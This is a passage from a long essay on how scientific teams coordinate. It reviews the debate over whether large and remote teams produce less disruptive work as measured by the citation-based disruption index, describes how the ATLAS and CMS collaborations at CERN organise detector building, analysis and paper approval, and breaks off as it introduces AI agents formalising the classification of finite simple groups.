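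When all team members were in the same city, 28% of papers were disruptive, compared with 22% when the average distance between them was more than 600 km. For patents, the share fell from 67% to 55%. Most of this gap seems to reflect differences in who worked remotely and on what. Lin and colleagues adjusted for field, period, team size, experience, mix of disciplines and how closely the team members' networks overlapped, and compared each author's remote work with the same author's local work. After these adjustments, 20.4% of local teams' papers were disruptive, compared with 19.5% of remote teams' papers. For patents, the shares were 58.2% and 56.5%. These are relative losses of 3 to 4%. Citations over the first five years rose with distance.

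The raw figures help to separate the effect of distance from that of institutional boundaries. Lin and colleagues located authors by their institutions, so every remote team included at least two institutions. Among remote teams, 24% of papers by those within one time zone were disruptive, compared with 22% by those across time zones. The difference suggests that distance or working hours matter in addition to the boundary, though teams across time zones may also differ in other ways.

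The larger effect was on who did what. Lin and colleagues collected author contribution statements from 89,575 papers published in *Nature*, *Science*, *PNAS* and *PLOS ONE* between 2003 and 2020, then compared the roles of 21,373 scientists who had worked in both kinds of team.

| Contribution | Share of scientists in local teams | Share of the same scientists in remote teams |
|---|---|---|
| Conceiving the research | 63% | 51% |
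| Writing the paper | 60% | 49% |
| Analysing data | 58% | 50% |
| Performing experiments | 42% | 43% |

Two authors on a remote team were also less likely to have conceived the research together (28%) than two authors on a local team (34%). On remote teams, the share fell as the gap between the two authors' citation counts grew, from 33% for equally cited authors to 23% for the most unequal pairs. The gap made no difference on local teams. Less established researchers therefore helped plan the research less often when they worked at a distance from a prominent colleague.

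People who missed the discussions in which a team chose its question and method have to learn the reasons some other way. Adding distant specialists can therefore add more people who work on a result than people who can explain why the team did what it did. But helping to conceive a project isn't the same as understanding it, and someone who only ran the experiments may be able to explain all of it.

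Lin and colleagues found the disadvantage in disruption in every period they examined, so it wasn't limited to the technology of 2000. However, their data end in 2020, just as the pandemic made remote work routine. For later years, the National Academies describe a study by Gibbs and colleagues of more than 48,000 information technology staff at a firm in India. When the staff began working from home, they submitted as many ideas for innovations as before, but the average quality fell. When they later split their time between home and office, they submitted fewer ideas. Gibbs and colleagues attribute the decline partly to the loss of chance conversations. All the staff worked for one firm, so differences between institutions can't explain the decline.

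Newer tools also include language models that summarise meetings. The National Academies say it is still unclear whether the collaborative features of such software make scientific teams more effective. They caution that much of what people know about teamwork comes from other kinds of team, and call for studies of how virtual tools work for teams with different locations and schedules.

Their 2015 report had advised leaders of dispersed teams to consider giving some tasks to a semi-independent unit at each site, which reduces the need for constant electronic communication. It also recommended activities to build shared knowledge, such as developing a common vocabulary. Semi-independent units are a form of modular work, and the shared activities use up some of the time that the units save. Researchers have little evidence about how much the time spent on these activities improves understanding.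 The National Academies point out that evaluations of scientific teams concentrate on publications and give too little attention to how teams function and how the work affects their members.

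## Whether large scientific teams are less disruptive

Counting papers doesn't show what kind of work a team does. A large team might publish many papers and still avoid any idea that its members can't easily agree on. In 2019 three researchers reported that large teams mostly extend existing ideas, while small teams more often replace them. This seems to suggest people lose something besides time when they work in large groups. But the finding depends on one way of scoring citations, and researchers still disagree about how much the score reflects the teams and how much it reflects the length of their papers' reference lists.

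### How the disruption index works

Russell Funk and Jason Owen-Smith proposed the disruption index, D, in 2017 to study patents. They reasoned that if a new work replaces earlier work, later authors can cite the new one and stop citing what it was built on. If it extends earlier work, they will tend to cite both. For any paper, let N_F be the number of later papers that cite it but none of its references, N_B the number that cite both it and at least one of its references, and N_R the number that cite at least one of its references but not the paper itself. Then

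D = (N_F − N_B)/(N_F + N_B + N_R).

The score runs from −1 to +1. Researchers call a paper with a positive score disruptive and one with a negative score developmental.

Suppose a paper has three references. Eight later papers cite it but none of its references, four cite it and at least one reference, and eight cite at least one reference but not the paper. D is then (8 − 4)/20, or 0.2. If all twelve papers that cite it had also cited one of its references, D would be −0.6. If 88 papers rather than eight had cited only the references, D would fall from 0.2 to 0.04, even though the twelve papers' citations were unchanged.

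Many papers have at least one popular reference, so most real scores are close to zero. The index also assumes that authors cite the work they rely on. Leibel and Bornmann (2025) point out in *Introducing multiverse analysis to bibliometrics* that people also cite papers to criticise them, to support a rhetorical point or out of habit.

### The 2019 study

Wu, Wang and Evans (2019) collected more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects from 1954 to 2014 for *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology*. They could calculate D for only about 24 million papers, 2.5 million patents and 26,900 projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, because the rest lacked the necessary citation links. For software, they counted it as a citation when one project copied another's code and built on it.

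In all three collections, D fell as teams grew. Wu and colleagues ranked the works by D, and between teams of one and teams of 50, the average rank fell by 70 percentile points for papers, 30 for patents and 50 for software. Teams that large are rare, but the difference was already clear among papers with ten authors or fewer, which made up 98% of the papers. Of the single-author papers, 8.6% were in the most disruptive 5%, compared with 1.4% of the ten-author papers. The ten-author papers were also 50% more likely than average to be among the most cited 5%, so other researchers were reading them.

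Large teams may attract different people or work on different subjects, so Wu and colleagues adjusted for publication year and field, and compared papers that the same author had written in teams of different sizes. D still fell as teams grew. It fell in 91% of journals with more than 3,000 papers, and it fell both among papers with figures and among papers without them, a rough proxy for experimental and theoretical work. It also fell after they removed self-citations, which rise from 2.9% of the total for single authors to about 30% for teams of 50 or more. The exceptions to this pattern were engineering and computer science, where researchers publish much of their work at conferences that the database didn't cover.

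Small teams cited older and less popular work, while large teams cited recent successes. In the University of Chicago's *Bigger teams aren’t always better in science and tech*, James Evans described bigger teams as "always building on yesterday's hits". Wu and colleagues suggest that large teams need a steady supply of money and good results, which makes failure more damaging for them. They also mention experiments in which people in large groups produced fewer ideas and tended to neutralise each other's viewpoints.

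To check that D matched what scientists mean by disruption, the researchers asked 20 scholars to name disruptive and developmental papers in their fields. Those named as disruptive had an average D of 0.215, and those named as developmental averaged −0.011. This is reassuring, though the scholars had first seen a definition and an example of each kind, so they weren't working entirely from their own idea of disruption.

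### Has science as a whole become less disruptive?

In 2023 Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk used the index to compare periods instead of teams. Their study in *Nature* covered 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents, according to The Economist, and concluded that both had become far less disruptive since the 1950s. Teams had grown over the same decades, so larger teams were one possible cause.

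Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, traced much of the decline to papers whose database records list no references. No citations to such a paper's references can be counted, so N_B and N_R are zero, and D is exactly 1 as soon as anyone cites the paper. A bug in the plotting software had omitted 972,161 papers with D = 1 from the 2023 study's histograms, but the averages still included them. When Holst and colleagues removed them, the decline almost disappeared for papers and became much smaller for patents. They also checked 100 papers with no references recorded in an open database and found that 93 had references in the original document. Such gaps are more common in older records, which made early science look more disruptive than it was.

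Papers with D = 1 made up only 4.3% of the 2023 sample, but they strongly affect the average because nearly all other papers score close to zero. They add 0.043 to the average, which was about 0.040 for the whole sample, so the other 95.7% of papers must have averaged slightly less than zero.

Park, Leahey and Funk (2025) replied to the critics in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*. They removed the papers without references from the critics' data and still found that average disruptiveness fell by 15.5 percentile points between 1945 and 2010. In their original data, after a separate adjustment for such papers, D fell by 0.082. They also found that a fifth of the critics' sample wasn't research but items such as editorials, obituaries and 456 *For Dummies* guides, which have no references because their authors didn't cite anything. Of the 100 papers the critics had looked up,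 48 were also in Web of Science, the main database of the 2023 study, which had correctly recorded the references of 45 of them. The sample of 100 is therefore better evidence of errors in the critics' database than in Web of Science.

*Nature* published the critique and a reply on 12 August 2026. The 2024 version of the critique called data errors the "hidden drivers" of the decline, but the published title says only that they "can partially drive" it (Vrije Universiteit Brussel, 2026). The university, where Holst works, adds that correcting the errors doesn't show that science is becoming more groundbreaking. INSEAD, the business school where Park works, counts more than 100 independent studies that found a decline. Studies that use D or a close variant may share its faults, so those that analyse text or other data instead of citations are more useful. Some decline probably remains after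 the corrections, but its size is uncertain.

### Longer reference lists

D depends on which works a paper cites, and a missing reference list is an extreme case of this problem. Suppose the invented paper had listed a fourth, very popular reference. Three of the eight papers that cited the invented paper but none of its other references also cite this work, and 80 further papers cite it without citing the invented paper. N_F falls from 8 to 5, N_B rises from 4 to 7 and N_R rises from 8 to 88. D changes from 0.2 to −0.02, though nothing about the research or its readers has changed.

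Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2024), in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*, separate the two effects by rewriting the formula. If R = N_R/(N_F + N_B), then

D = [(N_F − N_B)/(N_F + N_B)]/(1 + R).

The part in square brackets lies between −1 and +1, but R has no upper limit and tends to grow as reference lists lengthen, which pushes scores towards zero. The average paper in *Nature* had 7 references in 1970 and 51 in 2020.

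Petersen and colleagues compared 18,644 articles that *PNAS* published from 2011 to 2015, some in its ordinary format and some in a longer, online-only format called PNAS Plus. The journal's editors handled both in the same way. The longer articles had 57 references on average, against 41 for the others, but had similar numbers of authors and citations. The longer articles' D scores were slightly closer to zero, and their longer reference lists accounted for the whole difference. This is good evidence that long reference lists move D toward zero, but it can't show whether large teams are more or less disruptive.

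Petersen and colleagues analyzed 7.8 million papers from 1995 to 2015, adjusting for the number of references and citations. After this adjustment, the disruption score D rose very weakly with team size. Papers with 2 authors and papers with 25 differed by 0.09 standard deviations, which the researchers regarded as noise.

They also objected to the use of percentiles, because so many scores lie close together that a tiny change in D can move a paper past millions of others. In the 2019 study, for example, review articles had an average D of −0.0009, which put them at the 46th percentile, while the research they reviewed averaged 0.0008, at the 77th. A difference of less than 0.002, on a scale from −1 to +1, produced a gap of 31 percentile points.

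Their criticism also applies to the study of remote teams by Lin, Frey and Wu, which classed papers as disruptive if D was positive. Using only the sign avoids the shrinkage towards zero, but one more reference can still turn a positive score into a negative one.

### How long to wait for citations

Lingfei Wu, the first author of the 2019 study, defended it with two colleagues in *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index* (Lin, Li and Wu, 2025). Petersen's group had counted citations for only five years after publication, and small teams' papers often take longer to attract attention. With a five-year window, Lin and colleagues also found that D rose with team size, even with the same adjustments for references and citations. This increase shrank as they lengthened the window, and at ten years or more D fell as teams grew.

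The papers with longer windows were necessarily older, so a difference between generations might have explained the change. The researchers therefore compared a short window with a long one for papers from a single year, 2005. The slope changed direction again, which makes the window the more likely cause.

Leibel and Bornmann, who took part in neither study, tested how much the answer depends on such choices. They used multiverse analysis, which runs every combination of reasonable choices instead of picking one. They used 108,322 papers from 2000 to 2005, mostly in biology and medicine, and kept only papers whose references were all in the database. They then varied the definition of D, the citation window, the adjustments and the treatment of extreme cases, which gave 320 combinations. D fell significantly with team size in 222 of them and rose significantly in 38. In the other 60, the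 slope was not significant.

The results favoured small teams more when the analysis compared papers by the same author, and less when it adjusted for citation counts. Leibel and Bornmann thought a sound analysis should do both and should wait more than five years after publication before measuring disruption. Of the 60 combinations of analytical choices that met these criteria, 58 showed a significant fall in disruption as team size increased, and none showed a significant rise.

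However, the fall was very small. On average, a paper by seven authors scored about 5% of a standard deviation lower than one by two, while the gap between a typical author and one in the most disruptive tenth was 30%. Leibel and Bornmann concluded that, for practical purposes, small and large teams contribute about equally to both kinds of work.

They kept analyses with and without an adjustment for the number of references, because they couldn't tell which was right. If large teams have longer reference lists only because each author adds some favourite papers, list length distorts the comparison and researchers should adjust for it. But a small team may have a short list because its idea has few predecessors, and adjusting would then remove part of the difference they were studying. For example, the paper that introduced the h-index, a widely used measure of a researcher's citations, had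 only six references.

### A new index and the opposite result

Huang and Xie argued that the length of a paper's reference list distorts the comparison. In October 2026 they analysed 47 million papers with at least five references and found that average D fell steeply as lists grew to about 30 references, then levelled off near zero. About 85% of the fall remained when they randomly shuffled the links in the citation network, which destroyed any information about which papers had replaced earlier work.

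Larger teams don't always cite more references than single authors. In the 2000s, papers by single authors averaged 32.9 references, those by teams of four 27.9, and those by teams of ten or more 34.8. But single authors more often have very short reference lists, and the disruption score D is highest for papers with such lists.

Huang and Xie then randomly deleted references from the papers of larger teams until the papers of each team size had the same mix of reference-list lengths as single-author papers. When they recalculated D, it rose with team size instead of falling, whether they counted citations for 2 years, 30 years or without limit.

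They present this as a check on the index, not as an estimate of what happens when a team adds an author. The check has a weakness, because they shortened only the larger teams' reference lists. A paper with 15 references probably cites the 15 works closest to its subject. Cutting a list of 30 in half at random removes about half of the closest works, so later papers that cite both the paper and those works can appear to cite the paper alone. This could make papers with shortened lists look more disruptive than papers whose lists were that length to begin with.

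Huang and Xie also proposed a one-reference index, which calculates D as if the paper had only one reference and averages the results across its references. They estimated this average from 30 references drawn at random for each paper, with repeats allowed. Adding a reference to the list no longer enlarges N_R in the calculations for the others. The average index rose from 0.19 for single authors to 0.25 for teams of ten or more. It rose with team size in every decade from the 1950s to the 2010s and in all four of the broad fields they examined.

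### The sodium condensate

Lin, Yang and Wu (2026), in *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science*, answered the same month with the example of a 1995 paper on Bose–Einstein condensation, a state in which extremely cold atoms behave like a single quantum object. One group had just produced the first such condensate in a dilute gas, using rubidium atoms. A second group then made one from sodium that was more than a hundred times larger, and one of its members, Wolfgang Ketterle, shared the 2001 Nobel Prize in Physics. The sodium paper was an important advance that strengthened the rubidium result rather than replacing it.

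The sodium paper has a D of −0.55 but scores +0.61 on the one-reference index. The scores for four of its twelve references in the database show why the two values differ.

| Reference | Approximate citations | Score of the sodium paper against it |
|---|---|---|
| Condensate in rubidium | more than 5,000 | −0.59 |
| Related experiment with lithium | more than 2,000 | −0.04 |
| A magnetic trap for atoms | 350 | +0.89 |
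| An optical trap for atoms | 150 | +0.96 |

Later authors usually cited the sodium and rubidium papers together. They rarely cited the earlier traps, which probably interested mainly people building similar equipment. The one-reference index gives a trap as much weight as the rubidium discovery, so the average of these four scores is about +0.31. Weighting each reference by its citations gives an average of roughly −0.34. Huang and Xie also defined a weighted version like this, but used the unweighted one for their main results.

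Lin and colleagues show that the problem isn't limited to this paper. Suppose N later papers cite the paper under study, a of them also cite a particular reference, and b papers cite only the reference. The score against that reference is

d = (N − 2a)/(N + b).

The score is negative only if a is more than half of N, and a can't be larger than the reference's own number of citations. So any reference with fewer than half as many citations as the new paper gives a positive score, whatever later authors thought of the two papers. For a paper with 4,000 citations and a reference with 150, the score can't be lower than 0.925. Most papers have a few famous references and many obscure ones, so a highly cited paper will usually get a high average.

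This offers another explanation for the rise with team size. Larger teams' papers have more citations on average, and that alone could raise their scores on the one-reference index. Lin and colleagues also found that, among papers with the same number of authors, the new index rose as reference lists grew longer, so it may have reversed the influence of list length rather than removing it as intended.

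Their evidence for the original finding is more limited. They took 9.4 million journal articles and compared papers with exactly 20, 30 or 40 references. In each group, papers with several authors were more likely than single-author papers to be among the 5% with the lowest D, especially if they had ten or more authors. This supports the claim that large teams' papers are more often strongly developmental. It doesn't show that they are less often disruptive, because large teams' papers could be more common at both extremes of D.

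The two groups also disagree about whether D depends on list length. Lin and colleagues found no consistent trend within each team size, whereas Huang and Xie found a steep fall. The groups used different samples, which may explain part of the disagreement. But the *PNAS* comparison and the shuffled citation networks both make it hard to believe that list length has no effect.

### What the Nobel Prize comparison tests

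Huang and Xie tested whether their index gave higher scores to papers that experts had already recognised as breakthroughs. They calculated the probability that a randomly chosen breakthrough paper scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one. Random guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect index would give 1. For Nobel Prize papers, the new index reached 0.98, compared with 0.73 for D. The new index also reached at least 0.94 on five other collections, including papers recognised by the Turing Award in computer science and the Lasker Awards in medicine. D did worse on all of them and fell to 0.26 on *Science* magazine's breakthroughs of the year, where it usually ranked the breakthrough below the ordinary paper.

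Lin and colleagues repeated the Nobel test with 511 prize-winning papers and 50,000 randomly chosen ones. They added a third measure, the absolute value of D.

| Measure | Discrimination of Nobel papers |
|---|---|
| One-reference index | 0.97 |
| D | 0.78 |
| D without its sign | 0.89 |

Huang and Xie infer that their index measures disruption better, because it more reliably identifies work that changed science. They add that prize-winning papers tend to have more authors than comparable papers, which would be surprising if large teams were rarely disruptive.

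Lin and colleagues reply that a Nobel Prize rewards important work, whether disruptive or developmental. Prize-winning papers were more than ten times as likely as ordinary ones to be highly disruptive, but also three to six times as likely to be strongly developmental. D gives developmental papers low scores, which the test counts as a failure. Ignoring the sign of D removes that penalty and closes a little over half of the gap between D and the new index. Of the 107 Nobel papers with a negative D, 106 had a positive score on the one-reference index.

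I find the second reading more convincing as an account of what the test measures.

Prizes can be used to test whether an index picks out important work, but not whether it can tell replacing an idea from extending one. The new index still does better than the absolute value of D, but this too could be because prize-winning papers have a great many citations, which almost guarantees a high score on the one-reference index. Huang and Xie ruled out the number of references as an explanation, since it reached only 0.31 to 0.65 on its own. A comparison with citation counts alone would be more revealing.

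The scholars' nominations from 2019 come closer to testing the disputed distinction, because the scholars had to sort papers into disruptive and developmental ones. It would be useful to see how the one-reference index ranks the same papers.

### How much is settled

Citation habits unrelated to the quality or novelty of the research can change both D and the one-reference index. For D, the main problems are missing references and long reference lists, and percentiles make small differences look large. The fall of 70 percentile points is therefore a poor guide to how much teams of different sizes differ.

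When researchers use D, wait at least ten years and compare papers by the same author, larger teams score slightly lower. Half of Leibel and Bornmann's 60 preferred analyses also adjusted for the length of the reference list, and larger teams still scored lower in nearly all of those. Huang and Xie found the opposite after deleting references to make the lists equally long, but they compared papers by different people. Differences in who joins large teams may explain some of their reversal, though the deleted references and the different samples could also explain it.

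Whether large teams are less disruptive in the ordinary sense of the word remains open. Leibel and Bornmann found a small disadvantage, but they assumed, without testing, that D measures disruption. Larrègue and Gingras (2026) reject that assumption in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*, a response to a paper in *Science* that reported that disruption declines with academic age and linked the decline to the absence of mandatory retirement. A difference of a few hundredths of a standard deviation is a weak basis for decisions about retirement or the size of research teams.

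### Why a low score is not a coordination cost

D is calculated from citations made after a paper is published, so it doesn't measure coordination costs, such as how long a team spent in meetings, how much work it repeated or whether its members understood each other's parts. A paper could be disruptive or developmental however well the team coordinated.

Coordination could still have some influence, because a team may drop unusual ideas if every member has to agree to pursue them. But there are at least three other explanations for a low disruption score. Large teams may choose different problems, since confirming an existing prediction sometimes takes expensive equipment and many people. Funders may prefer proposals that build on recent successes. And a team with many salaries to pay may be cautious even if its members communicate perfectly.

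Wu and colleagues' data suggest that funding affects how disruptive a team's work is. Among papers from 2004 to 2014 that acknowledged money from major government agencies, small teams were as developmental as large ones. A team of three has only three pairs of people to keep informed, so communication is unlikely to explain its low disruption score. The agencies may have chosen safe projects, or the teams may have felt bound by their proposals. But these papers had at most ten years to collect citations, which may have hidden some of the small teams' disruptive work.

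A low D may even be a sign of successful integration. Review articles, which bring separate results together so that other people can use them, have a slightly negative average score. The sodium paper helped to establish that condensation was not peculiar to rubidium, and later papers cited the two discoveries together because they were closely related. Specialists trying to keep up with results from AI systems would have to do a lot of this integration, checking each result against what people already know and explaining how the two fit. If they did it well, their papers would probably score as developmental.

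## The particle physics collaborations at CERN

The clearest example of thousands of specialists producing results together comes from CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. Its Large Hadron Collider (LHC) collides protons in an underground ring 27 km around. The ATLAS and CMS collaborations each built and now run a detector on this ring to record the collisions. *Reproducibility and Replication of Experimental Particle Physics Results* (Junk and Lyons, 2020) reports that each collaboration has more than 3,000 physicists. In 2012 both found the Higgs boson, a particle associated with the field that gives other fundamental particles their mass. In 2015 they published a joint measurement of the boson's mass in a paper with more than 5,000 authors.

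If all 3,000 members of one collaboration had to talk to each other, they would have about 4.5 million links to maintain. They avoid most of these by dividing the work. CERN runs the collider, each collaboration runs its detector, and small teams within the collaboration analyse the data. Merz and Sorgner (2022) point out in *Organizational complexity in big science* that this division lets members of the ATLAS collaboration concentrate on the detector and leave the collider's problems to CERN. The two groups still have to coordinate, so ATLAS has a technical coordinator, always a CERN employee, who deals with the collider's staff.

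### Agreeing on a detector

The ATLAS detector weighs about 7,000 tons and has about 100 million readout channels. Its inner layers track charged particles, its middle layers measure energy, and its outer layers detect muons, which pass through the inner and middle layers. Different groups built different layers, so the work appears to have been modular, with interfaces agreed in advance.

In *Justification and Interlaced Knowledge at ATLAS, CERN*, a study of how the detector's design emerged after 1992, Tuertscher, Garud and Kumaraswamy (2014) found that the groups building it couldn't fix the interfaces between components in advance. Nobody knew which technologies would work, each choice of component limited the others, and no person or office knew enough to impose a design. Groups with competing designs had to defend them to specialists in other parts of the detector, and in these arguments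 people learned about components they weren't building. Tuertscher and colleagues call the resulting pockets of shared knowledge, within and between groups, "interlaced knowledge". They credit it with letting the groups work in parallel and with limiting the problems that appeared when the parts were put together.

ATLAS's approach falls between the two policies that Brooks considered for OS/360, which were to show every programmer everything or only the interfaces. ATLAS members could all consult the same documents, tools and simulations, but they shared detailed knowledge only in some areas. Sharing even that much took years of argument, so the groups did a large part of their coordination work before they had a detector.

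Max Boisot and his colleagues wrote a book about this organisation, *Collisions and Collaboration*. Spinuzzi (2013) notes in *Reading :: Collisions and Collaboration* that one of the book's main terms is "adhocracy", a network of experts who organise their work in projects and share authority over decisions. Slides on ATLAS published by GCPH (2010), a public health research centre in Glasgow, compare traffic lights, which stand for control from above, with a roundabout, where drivers adjust to each other around an object they can all see. Physicists may adjust to each other around the detector in a similar way.

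The 30 ATLAS members whom Merz and Sorgner interviewed typically described the collaboration as "bureaucratic". One senior scientist recalled that in earlier experiments people discussed who should be the next physics coordinator and then voted. ATLAS now has a search committee, a shortlist and a formal election. One committee chooses conference speakers, and another maintains a database of candidates and checks that the choices are fair. When no eligible speaker wants to attend a conference, someone has to negotiate an exception. Merz and Sorgner conclude that such rules move complexity elsewhere more than they reduce it. But members also told them that the rules reduced internal competition and kept everything in place, so the added procedure isn't simply waste.

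### From collisions to a paper

Protons collide about a billion times a second inside each detector, which can record at most about 1,000 of these collisions a second. A system called the trigger selects roughly one in a million to keep, and the rest are lost. Other programs turn the recorded signals into particle tracks, and everyone in the collaboration works from the same reconstructed data.

ATLAS also has standard analysis tools. Dedicated groups test how well each algorithm identifies particles by comparing its results on simulated and real data, and analysts can then use it without repeating the tests. This probably saves the collaboration more work than anything else it does, because members do the hardest integration once, when they calibrate the detector and check the software, and hundreds of papers then rely on it.

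The teams that analyse the data are much smaller than the collaboration. Symmetry's *Behind the scenes of the CMS experiment’s 1000th paper* describes a search for a rare process in which one collision produces three heavy particles called W and Z bosons. A few physicists from the US laboratory Fermilab and the University of California San Diego began the search, and groups from three other institutions joined later. They used blind analysis, hiding the decisive data from themselves until reviewers had approved their method. Otherwise they might have adjusted the method, even without noticing, until it gave the result they hoped for.

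A paper then needs the collaboration's approval. *A continuous integration and web framework in support of the ATLAS Publication Process* (Araque Espinosa, Baldi Levcovitz and colleagues, 2020) describes the ATLAS procedure, and the table compares it with one that CMS described in 2011.

| Stage | ATLAS | CMS |
|---|---|---|
| Starting | Coordinators oversee an analysis team, and an editorial board forms to review its work | Coordinators accept a proposal and list it in a database open to all members |
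| Expert review | The editorial board decides whether the analysis is worth publishing | The team presents its work at a meeting, then answers to a committee of about three |
| Review by all members | The draft circulates twice, with a meeting after each round | Members question the team at an approval talk and comment on the draft |
| Final approval | The publication committee's chair and the collaboration's elected head sign off | The authors and reviewers go through the whole paper, and the publication committee approves it |

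Only then does the paper go to a journal, whose own referees review it. By CMS's account, they seldom ask for major changes.

ATLAS and CMS also check each other. They have different detectors and different people, so a fault in one detector shouldn't appear in the other's results. Under the field's rule, they can claim a discovery only if the probability of data at least as striking would be below 2.87 × 10⁻⁷, or about one in 3.5 million, if the new particle or process did not exist. Some other fields accept one in 20. But the two experiments share a collider and a theory, and a mistake in either could mislead both. Junk and Lyons include a case from particle physics in which other groups replicated a result that later turned out to be wrong.

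### What the coordination costs

The physicists who wrote CMS's 1000th paper worked on it for three years. Their first attempt wasn't sensitive enough to detect the process they were looking for, and they published it in March 2019 as the collaboration's 899th paper. They spent nine months reworking the analysis, and the final review took four months, about a ninth of the three years. One of them said in Symmetry that colleagues are "extra stringent" about discoveries, so an ordinary paper may pass review more quickly.

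Students and postdoctoral researchers can leave ATLAS before the collaboration approves their paper, as ATLAS (2020) acknowledges in a statement on how it recognises individuals' work. CMS reports the same problem and adds that in some countries students can't receive a doctorate until a journal has accepted their paper.

The share of time that members spend on coordination is harder to estimate. In a survey by the European Committee for Future Accelerators (ECFA), most of the early-career researchers surveyed spent no more than 20% of their time on "service work" for their collaborations (*Results of the 2022 ECFA Early-Career Researchers Panel survey on career prospects*, 2024). About 10% did none, and another 10% spent more than half their time on it. At ATLAS, service work includes coordinating a group, monitoring the detector and maintaining software, so the figures cover more than coordination.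 They probably leave out ordinary meetings and reading colleagues' drafts, which are also coordination.

The collaborations require members to share this work. ATLAS gives each institution a quota proportional to its number of authors. Under the rules on CMS's *Authorship* page, new members can sign papers only after a year in the collaboration and six months of service work, or four months if they registered after 1 July 2025.

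CMS went from its 899th paper to its 1000th in 15 months, a rate of roughly 80 a year, or one for every 37 or so members. If a careful reading takes half a day, reading them all would take one person 40 working days a year. If AI systems raised the output tenfold, it would take 400. Recruiting more physicists would help only if they divided the papers among themselves, and then each would know a smaller share of the collaboration's results.

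### Who understands the whole result

Members already divide the reading among themselves. CMS says every member has the right and duty to contribute to a paper, but not everyone will look at all the documentation. A name on the author list therefore doesn't mean the person has checked the result. ATLAS lists all its members, in alphabetical order, on its physics papers because each result depends on the people who built and calibrated the detector, wrote the software and simulated the collisions. In both collaborations, people remain on the list for a year after they leave.

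Each author therefore takes most of the paper on trust. The analysts rely on other people's calibration and particle identification, and the detector builders rely on the analysts' statistics. In *How Superorganisms Change*, Karin Knorr-Cetina explains why this trust held in the CERN experiments she observed around 1990. Physicists expected to need each other again for the next experiment, so they had good reason to earn each other's trust, and the collaboration needed less supervision.

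The physicists also talked constantly. Knorr-Cetina describes meetings of working groups, detector groups, institutes and whole collaborations, as well as "meetings after the meeting". Most of the talks were status reports, in which a group explained what it had done and what had gone wrong. One physicist told her that the main reason to attend conferences was to hear summaries, since the alternative was to read every paper. At a 1990 workshop on the planned LHC, working groups summarised their results, and speakers then summarised those summaries for everyone. Summaries save a lot of reading, but a listener can't check a result from a summary of a summary.

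Knorr-Cetina argues that the individual knower disappears in such experiments and that knowledge belongs to the collaboration as a whole. If so, the collaboration can keep that knowledge only while it has people who can vouch for each part. ATLAS and CMS probably have a shared understanding of most of their results, because some members have tested each part and others have questioned them about it. They could lose it if the experts on one part left. ATLAS warns that rewarding people mainly for analysis may drive away experts in hardware, software and operations, and CMS is also concerned that its members undervalue technical work.

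Reviewers from outside a subject can find problems that experts miss. When the draft of the 1000th paper went to the whole collaboration, comments from physicists in other specialities showed that readers could misinterpret the results, and the authors rewrote it. Other reviews are less thorough, and CMG, a group that reviews drafts for CMS, tells its members that a short review should at least cover the abstract, introduction, conclusion, plots and tables. The number of people who could comment, 3,000, is therefore a poor guide to how many have checked the physics.

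### What hierarchy costs the people lower down

Standard tools and approval committees also limit what junior members can try. A doctoral student told Merz and Sorgner that they had written an algorithm with results almost twice as good as the standard tool's. Other groups said the algorithm wasn't the standard because it was more complicated. Coordinators have to weigh a better result against the delay of testing a new method. ATLAS says that long approvals may discourage innovative methods.

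In *Flat teams drive scientific innovation*, Xu, Wu and Evans (2022) looked for such effects across science, using the 89,575 contribution statements that Lin, Frey and Wu also used to study remote teams. They classed authors as leading if they did work such as conceiving, designing, supervising or writing up the research, and as supporting if they only did work such as collecting data or commenting. A team's L ratio is the share of its authors who lead. The average was about 0.4, or four leading authors in a team of ten. "Flat" teams have a high ratio and "tall" teams a low one.

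Most papers have no contribution statement, so Xu and colleagues trained a model to estimate the share of authors who led the work for 16.4 million papers from 1950 to 2015. Flat teams more often combined topics that rarely appear together, and their papers scored as less developmental on the disruption index. Tall teams' papers received more citations in the first ten years but fewer after twenty. Leading authors published more when they worked in tall teams, while supporting authors published more in flat ones. The differences remained when the researchers compared the same person's work in different teams and adjusted for team size, field and funding. The share of teams in which fewer than half the authors led rose from 50% in 1950 to 70% in 2015.

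This suggests that much of the harm from a hierarchy falls on the people at the bottom. However, the estimated ratios correlated with the reported ones at only 0.66, so they captured less than half of the variation between teams. Xu and colleagues also say that the causes remain unclear. A well-understood problem may need one leader and many assistants, and would probably lead to less novel work however the team divided its roles. *Not Just Large* (2026), a study of tall teams in East Asia, notes that other definitions of leadership have led to the opposite conclusion about hierarchy and innovation.

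The results are also weak evidence about ATLAS or CMS, since the average team in the data had 4.8 authors, according to the preprint by Xu and colleagues. The researchers count coordinating as leading, so a team that needs many coordinators can look flat. The L ratio measures how widely a team shares the planning of its research, which matters for understanding, but not how much time the members spend keeping each other informed.

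### Why other fields can't easily copy the arrangement

Particle physicists have to cooperate because no single university could build the Large Hadron Collider, and they have to agree on what a detector should measure before they build it. Knorr Cetina found that they made the most important choices while a new experiment was forming, and that the work the detector required then set everyone's schedule. Scientists who can each afford their own laboratory have less reason to accept a common timetable or 3,000 co-authors. Knorr Cetina's *Epistemic Cultures* (1999) contrasts particle physics with molecular biology, whose laboratories she also studied.

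The physicists also share a theory, the Standard Model, which predicts what a collision should produce. The team that searched for three bosons knew from the theory where to look. Reviewers from other working groups know the same theory and statistical methods, so they can question an analysis without learning a new subject. In a field where specialists disagree about what counts as evidence, a committee of three might spend its entire four months on that question.

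AI systems could produce results in many subjects at once, with no common detector, data format or theory. Checking the shared parts once and reusing them, as the physicists do, would then save much less work. People trying to understand AI output would also have less time to organise themselves than ATLAS members, who had well over a decade before the first collisions. The ATLAS trigger discards whatever the detector can't record. People could also ignore most AI output, but they would first need a way to tell which results mattered.

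## The classification of finite simple groups, by mathematicians and by AI agents

The ATLAS and CMS collaborations have elected leaders, review committees and a detector that everyone must schedule their work around. Mathematicians proved the classification of finite simple groups with far less organisation. About 100 of them worked on it over several decades and published the proof in more than 500 articles. In October 2026 the company Axiom Math used AI agents to rewrite this proof in a form that a computer can check step by step, which took 24 days. (An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a code editor.) The two efforts can be compared because they concern the same theorem, although the agents started from the mathematicians' proof.

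### What the theorem lists

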